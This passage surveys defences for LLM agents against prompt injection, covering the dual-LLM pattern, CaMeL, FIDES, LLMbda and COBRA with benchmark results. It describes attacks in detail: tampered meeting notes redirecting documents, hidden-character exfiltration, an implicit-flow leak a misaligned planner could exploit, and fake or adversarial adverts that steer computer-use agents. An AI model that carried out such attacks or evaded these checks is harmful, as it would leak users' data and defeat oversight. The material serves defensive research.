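**Context minimization** addresses the user's own request, while the other five patterns mainly address text that the agent retrieves. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The system then deletes the request from the context before the model writes its reply, so the instruction cannot affect the reply. The model also loses any details in the request that the query left out. In a medical chatbot, a summary of the patient's symptoms might still carry an injection after the original message is deleted, so Beurer-Kellner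 and colleagues suggest giving the summary a rigid format or deleting it too.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends combining patterns. In its safest design for a coding agent, a separate model reads outside documentation and converts it into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, questioned whether that limit was strict enough to keep out malicious instructions. He suggested the function name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which fits within the limit and refers to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files without asking for confirmation.

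### How Bob's document reaches an attacker

In the calendar example, the recipient is safe because the address is in the plan. But often the system has to find the address in untrusted text because the user did not give it. CaMeL's designers used such a case in 2025 to show a weakness in the dual-LLM pattern. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged the flaw and said he had not known about it.

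The user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planner might write this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name     = reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
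```

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes and adds an instruction to give Bob's address as `bob@attacker.example`. The planner never receives this instruction, so the plan doesn't change. The controller finds the notes and passes them to the reader, which returns the attacker's address. The controller stores the address without showing it to the planner, fetches the document and sends it to the attacker.

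The assistant has taken the same five steps, in the same order, as it would have with untampered notes. A log of tool names alone would look the same in both cases. As with the Acme invoice, the split protects control flow but not data flow. Another line in the notes could change the name of the document, letting the attacker choose both the file and its recipient.

Checking the format of the reader's output does not prevent this. In a similar example from Willison, the program requires the reader to return a valid email address, but the attacker's address is valid too. Even a reader that resisted every injection would not be enough, since the attacker could replace Bob's address in the notes.

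An attacker may be able to obtain private data without changing the recipient. In one of the agents Dongol analyses, the plan is to read a user's private notes and an email from the attacker, have the reader draft a reply using both, and send the reply to the attacker. A hijacked reader can quote the notes in its reply, whereas an honest one bases its reply only on the email. Dongol proves that this agent can leak information that the same plan would never reveal with an honest reader.

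A developer could avoid this leak by keeping private data out of the reader's prompt, but some useful requests need it there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of replying to an email with information the sender wants from the user's recent mail. They warn that an injection could make the assistant search for other sensitive information and hide it in the reply using invisible characters. A user who checked the recipient and read the reply could still miss the leak. CaMeL keeps the split between planner and reader but adds labels and policies to control which values reach which tools.

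### Tasks whose steps are in the data

The request about Bob leaves two values open, but it does say what to do. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, sort requests by how much the user specifies:

- In a fully specified request, the user gives the action and all its details.
- In a "param-open" request, such as the one about Bob, the user gives the action but leaves details to the content.
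- In an "action-open" request, the user tells the agent to do whatever the content says.

In tests of ten defences with five models, attacks succeeded much more often on action-open requests, where the user tells the agent to follow instructions in the content. This is understandable, because an attacker's instruction may look like any other.

Strict separation prevents the planner from doing such tasks at all. Costa and colleagues give the example "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", and define the difference precisely. For any possible state of the data d, let S(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a response to the user, that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to every one of these sets:

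S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ S(d₃) ∩ … ≠ ∅

A task is data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the data says. For example, a to-do list might say "book the dentist" or "pay the gas bill", and no single sequence is right for both. The planner would have to read the list to choose its actions, and anyone who could add an entry could then give the planner instructions.

Willison's post opens with the wish for an assistant that can add the action items from a colleague's latest email to a to-do list. The dual-LLM pattern can do this because the reader can extract the items and the controller can store them without passing them to the planner. But if the user asks the assistant to carry out the items, the planner has to receive them, and they are untrusted text that the pattern is meant to keep away from it.

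In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested strict separation between two agents on 232 bug-fixing tasks. Each bug report contained an injected instruction to write a secret code to a file or to delete a file. An undefended agent completed 61.2% of the tasks, but the attack succeeded in 97.0%. Both figures fell to zero under an extreme version of the split, in which the agent that edited the code received nothing from the agent that read the report and so could not know which bug to fix. Willison's variable names would probably not have helped much, because fixing a bug requires understanding the report, not just passing it on.

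Hu and colleagues then let the agent that read the report send the other agent hints of up to 100 characters, with a detector to block suspicious ones. Task success rose to 62.5%, and none of the original attacks worked. A stronger attack, designed with knowledge of the system, made the reading agent forward hostile hints and succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. It never succeeded when the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, so chance seems to have played a large part. The design assumes that short injections rarely hijack a strong model, and the researchers acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee. Allowing longer hints improved task success but also made attacks more successful.

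Standard tests can make this limit look less important than it is. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark, require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. Existing tests also contain few helpful instructions from third parties, although a real checkout page may well say "Please log in first". On *AgentDyn*'s 60 tasks, which require replanning and include such instructions, defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness.

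*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that some tasks that seem to depend on the data become predictable when the planner includes checks for what it may find. But *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that developers have so far applied plan-first designs only in simple settings with a small, well-defined set of actions. A planner can prepare for a login page because login pages are common and similar, but it cannot write a branch in advance for every task someone might put on a to-do list.

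## Tracking where data came from: CaMeL and information-flow control

Under the dual-LLM pattern, an attacker can redirect Bob's document because nothing checks where the address came from before the email goes out. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps Willison's split between a planner that never sees untrusted text and a reader without tools. It adds a program that runs the plan, records where every value came from, and checks that record before each tool call. Security researchers call this approach information-flow control and have studied it in ordinary software since the 1970s.

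### How CaMeL runs a plan

The planner receives only the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted version of Python. Willison explains that CaMeL's designers chose Python because language models already write it well. The restrictions make it easier to follow data through the program. For instance, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that a plan cannot define its own functions.

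A custom interpreter breaks the plan into basic operations and runs them one at a time, attaching labels to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a system that checks CaMeL's plans before they run, describes two kinds of label: sources, which record where a value came from, and readers, which list who may see it. Values from the user's request count as trusted. Values from tools may be trusted, untrusted, or trusted only under conditions that the interpreter checks while the plan runs.

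When an operation combines two values, the interpreter also combines their labels. Costa and colleagues, who designed a related system at Microsoft, set out the usual rules:

sources(x and y) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A value computed from two others keeps the sources of both, because anyone who could have written either one could have influenced the result. Only people who may read both inputs may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text that draws on both. The interpreter can't tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so it gives the answer the combined labels of everything in the prompt. An address that the reader model extracts from the meeting notes is so treated as being as untrusted as the notes, even if the model extracted it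 correctly.

Here is the plan for Bob's document again, with the labels that matter:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")                        # untrusted
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)     # untrusted
name     = reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)  # untrusted
document = fetch_document(name)      # readers: the user and Bob
send_email(address, document)        # the interpreter checks the policy here
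```

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy to the arguments and their labels. A simple policy for `send_email` might be:

```
if recipient is untrusted and not in the user's contacts:
    ask the user
if recipient is not a permitted reader of the document:
    ask the user
otherwise:
    send
```

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the address is `bob@company.example`. It comes from an untrusted file, but it is in the user's contacts and Bob is allowed to read the document, so the interpreter sends the email without asking the user. If an attacker has made the reader return `bob@attacker.example`, the plan runs as before until the last line, where the interpreter stops because the address is unknown and comes from an untrusted source. It then shows the user the address and waits for a decision or, under a stricter policy, blocks the call.

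The attacker could instead change the name of the document rather than the address. The rule about readers stops the email if the notes now name a salary list that Bob isn't allowed to read, but if they name another document he is allowed to read, Bob gets the wrong file. The policy limits what the attacker can do, but it may still permit outcomes the user did not want.

Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and liked that it does not rely on more AI. A detector that catches 99% of injections is of little use against attackers who search for the other 1%. The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the reader could be a small model running on the user's own computer. The company hosting the planner would then see only the request.

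### FIDES: one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to plan every step in advance. FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so its planner chooses one tool call at a time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both systems as implementations of the dual-LLM pattern, since both can keep untrusted text out of the planner's context.

FIDES labels the context itself, which normally starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, the program compares each part's label with the context's. It hides any part that would make the context less trusted or more secret, and gives the planner a variable name instead. The planner might therefore see when an email arrived but only variable names for its subject and body, whereas Willison's design hides the whole email.

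The planner can open a variable, but its context then takes on the label of the variable's contents. If the text was untrusted, every later decision by the planner counts as untrusted too. One FIDES policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it is based entirely on trusted data. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Costa and colleagues point out that this confidentiality policy would not prevent an injection by itself, though it would limit what a successful one could leak. A policy can also set different rules for each argument of a tool call, for example by requiring a message's recipient to come from trusted data but allowing its text to come from a web search.

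FIDES makes an exception for values that can hold very little information. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. This task is data-dependent, so the planner has to learn something about the emails. FIDES can handle the request in five steps:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which stay hidden.
2. It has the reader determine whether they contain a meeting request, and the program restricts the answer to true or false.
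3. It opens the answer.
4. If the answer is true, it has the reader extract the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Opening the answer would normally make the context untrusted and block the calendar tool. So FIDES adds the type of a value to its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry:

boolean ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

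A policy can then accept an untrusted boolean where it would reject untrusted text. A boolean carries one bit and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which leaves little or no room for an instruction. Willison's exception for "urgent" and "not urgent" uses the same reasoning.

The attacker still controls that bit. Anyone can write an email that looks like a meeting request, and the sender then supplies the date and the participants. This is tolerable for a calendar entry but not for a payment. With ten yes-or-no answers, an attacker could steer an agent among up to 1,024 courses of action. Costa and colleagues left the exception out of their own tests because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it, so their results don't measure its safety.

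FIDES was tested on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Excluding cases the benchmark misjudged, an ordinary agent without policies allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES with its policies switched off allowed 21, because the planner could open hidden text and carry on. With policies on, neither agent allowed any. When there were no attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four settings without policies, but only 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% under the same policies, and its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger model.

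No attacks succeeded partly because of how the researchers assigned labels. AgentDojo does not provide labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company, however, has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. More developers now face this task because Microsoft added FIDES to its agent-building toolkit in May 2026, as announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

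### Noninterference

Because benchmarks cover only known attacks, researchers would ideally prove a property called noninterference: changing the untrusted inputs must not change the trusted outputs. Let P be the system, and let x and y be two complete sets of inputs. Write x ≈ y if they agree on everything trusted, however much they differ elsewhere. P satisfies noninterference if, for every x and y,

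x ≈ y ⟹ P(x) ≈ P(y)

For example, x might contain the original meeting notes and y the notes after an attacker edited them. If the email's recipient is supposed to be a trusted output, it must be the same in both cases. The formula also covers secrecy if ≈ means "agree on everything public". Changing a secret must then not change anything an outsider can see.

The definition rules out indirect influence as well as copying. Copying an account balance into an email is an explicit flow. Sending the word "hello" only when the balance is high is an implicit flow, because the recipient learns something about the balance even though the message does not contain it.

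FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which means it controls copying but not implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool with effects outsiders can see. CaMeL offers a NORMAL mode, which tracks data, and a STRICT mode, which also labels values with the conditions that control them.

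### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL's designers based their argument for its security on its design and left a formal treatment to later work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two ways for information to escape CaMeL's tracking.

One involves a branch that the program does not take. Suppose an account balance is secret. If a plan sends an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email because the decision to send it depends on a secret. But a plan can spread the decision over two flags, A and B, which both start as true and public. The plan clears A if the balance is high, then clears B if A is still true, then sends a fixed message if B is still true.

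| Balance | Flag A | Flag B | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | False, with a secret label | Still true and public, because the plan skips the step that would clear it | Sent |
| Low | Still true and public, because the plan skips the step that would clear it | False and public, because A looks public | Not sent |

The final value of B reveals whether the balance is high, but its label is public in both runs. The interpreter adds a secret label to a variable only when it runs the step that changes the variable, and when the balance is high, the step that would change B never runs. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974. The usual remedy is to stop the program whenever it is about to change a public variable because of a secret condition. Here, that would stop the first run at the step that clears A.

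Stopping a program can also reveal information, because an observer may notice that it stopped. Most systems of this kind allow one bit to leak this way per run. In CaMeL, however, the loop that retries a failed plan is ordinary Python code outside the interpreter, so each attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on errors from the previous one. If a secret determines whether a policy blocks an attempt, repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this risk, but offers no formal guarantee.

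Garby and colleagues also noticed that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a plan inserts it into fixed text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that its software inherits the flaw with untaken branches. The multi-agent design also lets untrusted data choose among branches already in the plan.

An attacker cannot exploit the two flags just by describing them in the meeting notes, because the planner does not read the notes. The plan would already have to use two flags, and a sound planner has little reason to do that when one condition is enough. A misaligned planner could write such a plan deliberately, and the interpreter would let the message through, so the flaw matters more for misalignment than for ordinary prompt injection.

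### A language with machine-checked guarantees

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents based on the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical model of computation. An LLMbda program can send a prompt to a model, receive a reply, make a temporary copy of a conversation and clear a conversation. Each conversation has a label, and any code a model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. A programmer can create a reader by running a prompt in a temporary, empty conversation. This makes the dual-LLM pattern one way to write an LLMbda program, and the labels still apply if the programmer isolates the reader badly.

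The definition of noninterference has to change slightly for such programs, because models answer at random and some runs never finish. For each input, a program has a probability of producing each outcome, and the probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the chance that the run produces no result. Take two inputs that look the same to an observer, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of what the observer sees in each case. The main theorem states that μ and ν are compatible, which means that some distribution ω satisfies

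μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and total(ω) ≤ 1

where the first two conditions hold for every outcome. Suppose the agent replies "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time for one secret, and the other way round for another. Then ω would need at least 60% for each reply, or 120% in total, so the program leaks. But suppose it replies "yes" 60% and "no" 30% of the time for one secret, and "yes" 50% and "no" 40% of the time for the other, with no result in the remaining 10% of runs. These are compatible, because ω can assign 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no".

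The observer can still learn a little from the second program. If Δ is the statistical distance between the two distributions and d is the probability that a run gives no result, then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2

In the example both sides equal 10%. For programs that always finish, the bound is zero and the distributions must be identical.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see. This version gives the same results for both inputs and finishes at least as often as the original, so its distribution can serve as ω. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that it matches the mathematical definition, so the theorem covers the program that actually calls the model. However, the theorem assumes that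 every tool and data source is part of the program, which is not true of a real bank or mailbox.

Strict noninterference would also block legitimate requests, such as sending a friend $50 using the payment details on their website. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` instruction that marks an untrusted value as trusted. It serves a similar purpose to FIDES's exception for booleans, but a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. Endorsing data can let an attacker influence an action, but a second theorem shows that it cannot cause secrets to leak.

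### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori. The planner first tries its plan on an artificial copy of the bank and corrects any errors there. Because the copy contains no real data, these attempts can't reveal secrets, which avoids the problem with CaMeL's retry loop. Only the finished plan runs on the user's accounts, which the benchmark also simulates.

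Randori was tested on 16 AgentDojo banking tasks with three models. Each task faced nine attacks, and every combination was run three times per model, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded. CaMeL was also run with two of the models, although some of its attacked runs did not finish.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
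| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

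CaMeL completed roughly half as many tasks with its policies switched on. Randori did much better with its checks always on, but the comparison is not entirely even because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies and its planner can decide in advance to endorse certain data. Without that option, Randori completed fewer tasks, though still more than CaMeL with policies. The size of the gap is uncertain because the tests covered only 16 different tasks and the margins of error are at least about 20 percentage points.

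Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without `endorse`, the policy blocks this attack, but it also blocks the legitimate payment. Labels cannot distinguish the two requests because both come from the same file.

The policies themselves prevented few attacks in this benchmark. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan first was generally enough to stop it. With policies off, CaMeL allowed only five successful attacks in 622 completed runs. On their own, these results don't seem to justify halving an agent's usefulness to prevent those five attacks. However, AgentDojo's attacks predate CaMeL,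 and an attacker who knew the plan was fixed would concentrate on the data, as in the attack on Bob's document.

Two of those five successes show that a planner can also undo the protection of a fixed plan. The user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a loop that translated each instruction into a call to the matching tool. The file's contents did not change this plan, but they determined which tools it called.

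### Comparing an agent with an honest version of itself

Noninterference also rejects some agents that work exactly as their users intend. Suppose that an assistant replies to meeting requests with the user's free times. The calendar is private, and changing it changes what an outsider receives, so the assistant violates noninterference. Dongol therefore proposes a different standard, relative security. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if, for any two possible secrets s₁ and s₂,

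the agent can reveal which is true ⟹ the reference agent can reveal which is true

The attacker may send the reference agent a different message from the one used in the attack. The calendar assistant passes even if an injection makes it send the free times, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained them too. It fails if an injection makes it send a password reset code.

Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to judge 25 small agents. Several are versions of the agent that reads a user's private notes and an attacker's email, and has a reader draft a reply.

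| Version | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Leaks | A hijacked reader can quote the notes in the reply. |
| CaMeL-style labels, with a rule against sending private values | Secure, whatever the reader does | The reply draws on the notes, so the rule blocks it. |
| The same, but the attacker can see the contents of blocked emails | Leaks | The blocked email can contain the notes. |
| The same labels and rule, but the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the reader's answer | Leaks | Both numbers are public, but the choice between them can depend on the notes. |

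The secure version is judged secure because it never replies, even when the reader is honest. Dongol acknowledges that an agent that may do nothing would also count as secure, so developers have to test usefulness separately. The version that sends 1 or 0 has an implicit flow, which the labels miss because they model CaMeL's NORMAL mode. STRICT mode is meant to catch this flow, but Dongol did not model that mode, and the two-flag leak shows that tracking conditions can still miss a leak.

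Relative security can also be too lenient. For example, a plan might let a stranger guess a secret number and tell them whether each guess is right. For any two numbers, some guess would tell them apart. The definition therefore allows an injection that makes the agent send the whole number, although an honest agent would reveal only one answer at a time. Dongol's stricter version rules this out by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen without knowledge of the secret.

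Some of the other verdicts concern user approval, which is also CaMeL's fallback when a policy is not satisfied. These verdicts apply to agents in which an injected model can call tools itself. If the user approves the email tool in general, an injected call can send private data and use up the approval, so the user's own reply never goes out. If the user approves the exact message, an injected call can send only that message, though someone who can observe the timing might still learn whether the private data matched it.

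### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees depend on correct labels and policies, and most also assume a trustworthy planner. Someone has to decide which sources to trust, who may read each document and which calls need a check, and keep those decisions up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's main limitations, along with the risk that users will tire of approval requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) expects organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. A mistake may also go unnoticed. If a company labels its suppliers' invoices as trusted, the false account number on the Acme invoice can pass the check even though the system enforces its policy correctly.

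Costa and colleagues, like Dongol, assume that the planner, its standing instructions and the user's messages can be trusted. The LLMbda result does not need that assumption, because a plan with no `endorse` instruction must comply with the policies even if an attacker has completely taken over the model that wrote it. This also limits a misaligned planner, since the checks do not depend on its cooperation. But if the plan may use `endorse`, the planner can approve any untrusted data.

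Labels are also poorly suited to catching a bad planner, because they record where data came from, not whether the planner used it well. FIDES labels the planner's decisions according to the data it has read, so a decision based only on the user's request counts as trusted. If a misaligned planner then invents an email address and writes it into a tool call, the address has the same label as one the user typed. A rule about who may read a document could still stop the planner from emailing it to that address, but no rule about origins or readers would stop it from paying the right supplier twice.

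## Computer use and teams of agents: what the split costs and what still gets through

Most of the results so far come from AgentDojo, where it is easy to plan without seeing what the tools return because the tools have names such as `send_email`, their outputs have a known structure, and one agent does all the work. Two studies from 2026 tested the split in harder settings: agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and teams of agents that give one another instructions.

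### Operating a screen the planner cannot see

A computer-use agent works with a mouse and keyboard. After each action it takes a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose the next click. This lets the agent use programs that have no special tools for it, but it also exposes the model to everything on the screen, including adverts and other people's messages.

If the planner never saw the screen, nothing on it could change the plan. But hiding the screen seems to make computer use impossible. Suppose a user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The planner doesn't know whether a browser is open, whether a cookie notice covers the page or where the search box is. A click needs coordinates, which depend on the layout of a page that isn't open yet, and the number of possible screens is almost unlimited.

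Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, argue that the planner does not have to predict the screen itself. It only has to predict the few situations that matter at each step, and these are much the same from one task to the next. Their planner writes a single program before anything runs, with a branch for each situation it expects. They call the method NOVA, for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", and the version built on CaMeL is CaMeL-NOVA. In simplified form, part of a plan for the forecast might look like this:

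```
screen = look("Is a browser open, and what does it show?")

if verify(screen, "a cookie notice covers the page"):
    click(find("the button that accepts cookies"))

if verify(screen, "a weather site is open"):
    click(find("the site's own search box"))
    type("Manchester")
elif verify(screen, "the desktop is showing"):
    click(find("the browser icon"))
    ...
```

The program observes by having the reader describe the screenshot or the page's DOM, the browser's structured list of everything on the page. It verifies by giving a model without tools that description and a prediction the planner wrote in advance. The model answers that they match, that they don't, or that the result is unclear, and the program takes the branch for that answer. The program acts by clicking at the coordinates that `find` returned, then checks whether the screen changed. If not, it tries again with a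 different description of the same button. The planner never receives any of these answers.

Foerster and colleagues also gave the planner standing advice on routines common to most tasks, such as dismissing cookie notices, recovering from a missed click and searching a site before leaving it. They report that making the design useful took about as much engineering as building an ordinary computer-use agent.

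The resulting plans are long. The table gives averages per plan.

| | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on a computer, generic instructions | CaMeL-NOVA on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that a given run never uses. The last row matters most for security. On AgentDojo, nearly four in five branch conditions depend only on values inside the plan, such as loop counters. But a typical CaMeL-NOVA plan has about 24 conditions that depend on what a model reports about an untrusted screen. A false report at any of these can change what the agent does.

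### Task success and token use

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They began with 60 tasks that UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate screens, had completed without protection. With UI-TARS as the reader, the split agent completed 11 of the 60 within three attempts when the planner had only generic instructions, and 35 when it had NOVA's instructions.

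The frontier model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, which had completed 109 tasks without protection. The split agent completed 62 of these within five attempts, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the design retains up to 57% of frontier performance. On the first attempt it completed only 31, or 28%. Counting the best of five attempts assumes that someone can tell which one worked, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have sent a message or deleted a file. The choice of tasks biases the result against the split agent, because it leaves out any task that only the split agent could have done.

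The study also reports a gain for small models. Over the whole benchmark, success rose from 24.4% for UI-TARS alone to 29.0% when a stronger model planned for it, but the split agent had three attempts at each task and UI-TARS alone had one. When both had one attempt per task, the split agent completed 51 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can check automatically, and UI-TARS alone completed 60.

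*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, allows a fairer comparison. It tested a similar branching design on 361 tasks, with the same model in both roles and up to five attempts for every agent. Success fell from 51.0% to 38.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 42.1% to 25.5% with Kimi K2.5. The effect varied widely by type of task. Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 74% to 30% on spreadsheet tasks but rose from 35% to 62% on image editing. This may be because the next step in a spreadsheet often depends on what the cells contain, while an image editor's menus are the same every time.

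The choice of planner made a large difference. When Foerster and colleagues tried nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and the two weakest completed 4 each. Weak planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens, and some wrote nearly the same plan on every attempt, so extra attempts seldom helped. Swapping the model that read the screen barely changed the results on the set of 60 tasks.

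The split also uses more tokens. On the same 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many as an unprotected agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planner at every step and sends it the whole history. The hosted models cost $5.40 with CaMeL-NOVA and $76.07 with FIDES, but on the set of 60 tasks the two systems solved almost the same number within five attempts, 39 and 40 respectively.

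For computer use, FIDES also had to give its planner yes-or-no answers, as in the earlier meeting-request example, so that the planner could choose between branches. Foerster and colleagues capped each run at 15 screen actions and 70 calls in total to limit how much information the planner could receive this way.

### Branch steering

An attacker can exploit a branching plan without any hidden instruction. The attacker changes what the reader sees, the reader reports something false, and execution takes a harmful branch already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues named this branch steering. It resembles the false account number on the Acme invoice, but here the false value can determine which actions the agent takes as well as the details of one action.

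Their main example exploits the cookie step. Almost every plan for a web task includes a call such as `find("the button that accepts cookies")`, so an attacker can rely on it. The attacker buys an advert that looks like a cookie notice. The reader finds the fake button, the program clicks it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Sites often check where their adverts lead, so the researchers also built a version in which the advert leads to a harmless site with laxer checks, where a second fake notice leads to the attacker's site. This works because the plan expects a cookie notice on each new page, and each call searches whatever page is showing.

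A policy for `send_email` can reject an address that came from an untrusted source. A policy for `click(412, 96)` has nothing comparable to check, because the coordinates don't show whether the click will accept cookies, delete a file or open another site. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran CaMeL without policies and tested two kinds of second opinion instead.

One check, called DOM consistency, has another model compare the reader's answer with the DOM. This can expose a fake notice in a standard Google banner, because the DOM labels the banner "Advertisement". It fails with HTML5 adverts, where the advertiser can supply code that replaces that label with its own. The other check, multi-modal consensus, adds a model from a different company that examines the screenshot. DOM consistency caught six of ten attacks that used standard banners, and consensus caught five of ten that used HTML5.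 DOM consistency also stopped four of 17 harmless tasks and consensus stopped three, almost always because they flagged a real cookie notice as fake. Adding consensus raised token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

The researchers then defeated both checks with a banner that looked like random noise. They used UI-TARS's internal calculations to adjust the banner's pixels until the model clicked on a particular drug instead of a database of natural products. Neither the screenshot nor the DOM contained anything suspicious, and the model gave a plausible reason for its choice, that the drug counted as a natural product. The researchers demonstrated this on one page against one model whose weights are public, so the result shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

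The idea of redundant checks comes from fault-tolerant computing, where separate versions of a program seldom fail in the same way by accident. An attacker can deliberately make the checks fail together by designing the picture, the DOM text and the answer the reader will give, and adjusting them until they match. A stricter checker catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine cookie notices.

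Branch steering still lets an attacker do much less than an ordinary hijack. One false answer is enough to send the agent to another site or make its task fail. But to divert a bank transfer, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a transfer, a user logged in at the right moment, and at least two false answers that fit together, such as one for the recipient field and one for the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that reads something and later sends something.

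However, control-flow integrity guarantees less when an agent operates a screen than when it calls named tools. If a plan contains `send_email` and no other tool, the agent can only send email. If the plan contains `click`, the guarantee covers the click but not its effect.

### Limits for each branch

The web request that a click triggers usually has a fixed meaning, even though the click itself may not. Zingrillo and colleagues use this in COBRA, the design behind the 361-task comparison. Before the run, the planner attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may submit. A proxy, a program between the agent and the network, checks every outgoing request against the limits for the current branch. If the branch permits a payment of $40, the proxy blocks a request to pay $80, whatever the agent clicked to produce it.

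COBRA was tested on a purpose-built benchmark of 101 tasks, with attacks that mostly rely on false data. The attacks that could be run against every agent succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against the earlier dual-LLM agent. COBRA blocked these and all the others, 199 in total. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if a request breaks the limits of the current branch. The result therefore shows that COBRA enforces its limits reliably, but not that those limits cover everything the user cares about. For example, an attacker may be able to steer the agent from one permitted branch to another that is less suitable without breaking any limit.

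COBRA also depends on an approved description of what each site's requests do. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, an existing benchmark for web agents, all 14 attacks that misused an operation on a permitted site succeeded when COBRA lacked these descriptions, and none did when it had them. Few websites publish such descriptions, but Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a site and drafts one. Its drafts included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks. COBRA cannot check actions that bypass its proxies, such as a desktop program writing to disk, or information that appears on the screen but not in the request, such as a price.

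### From one agent's data to another's instructions

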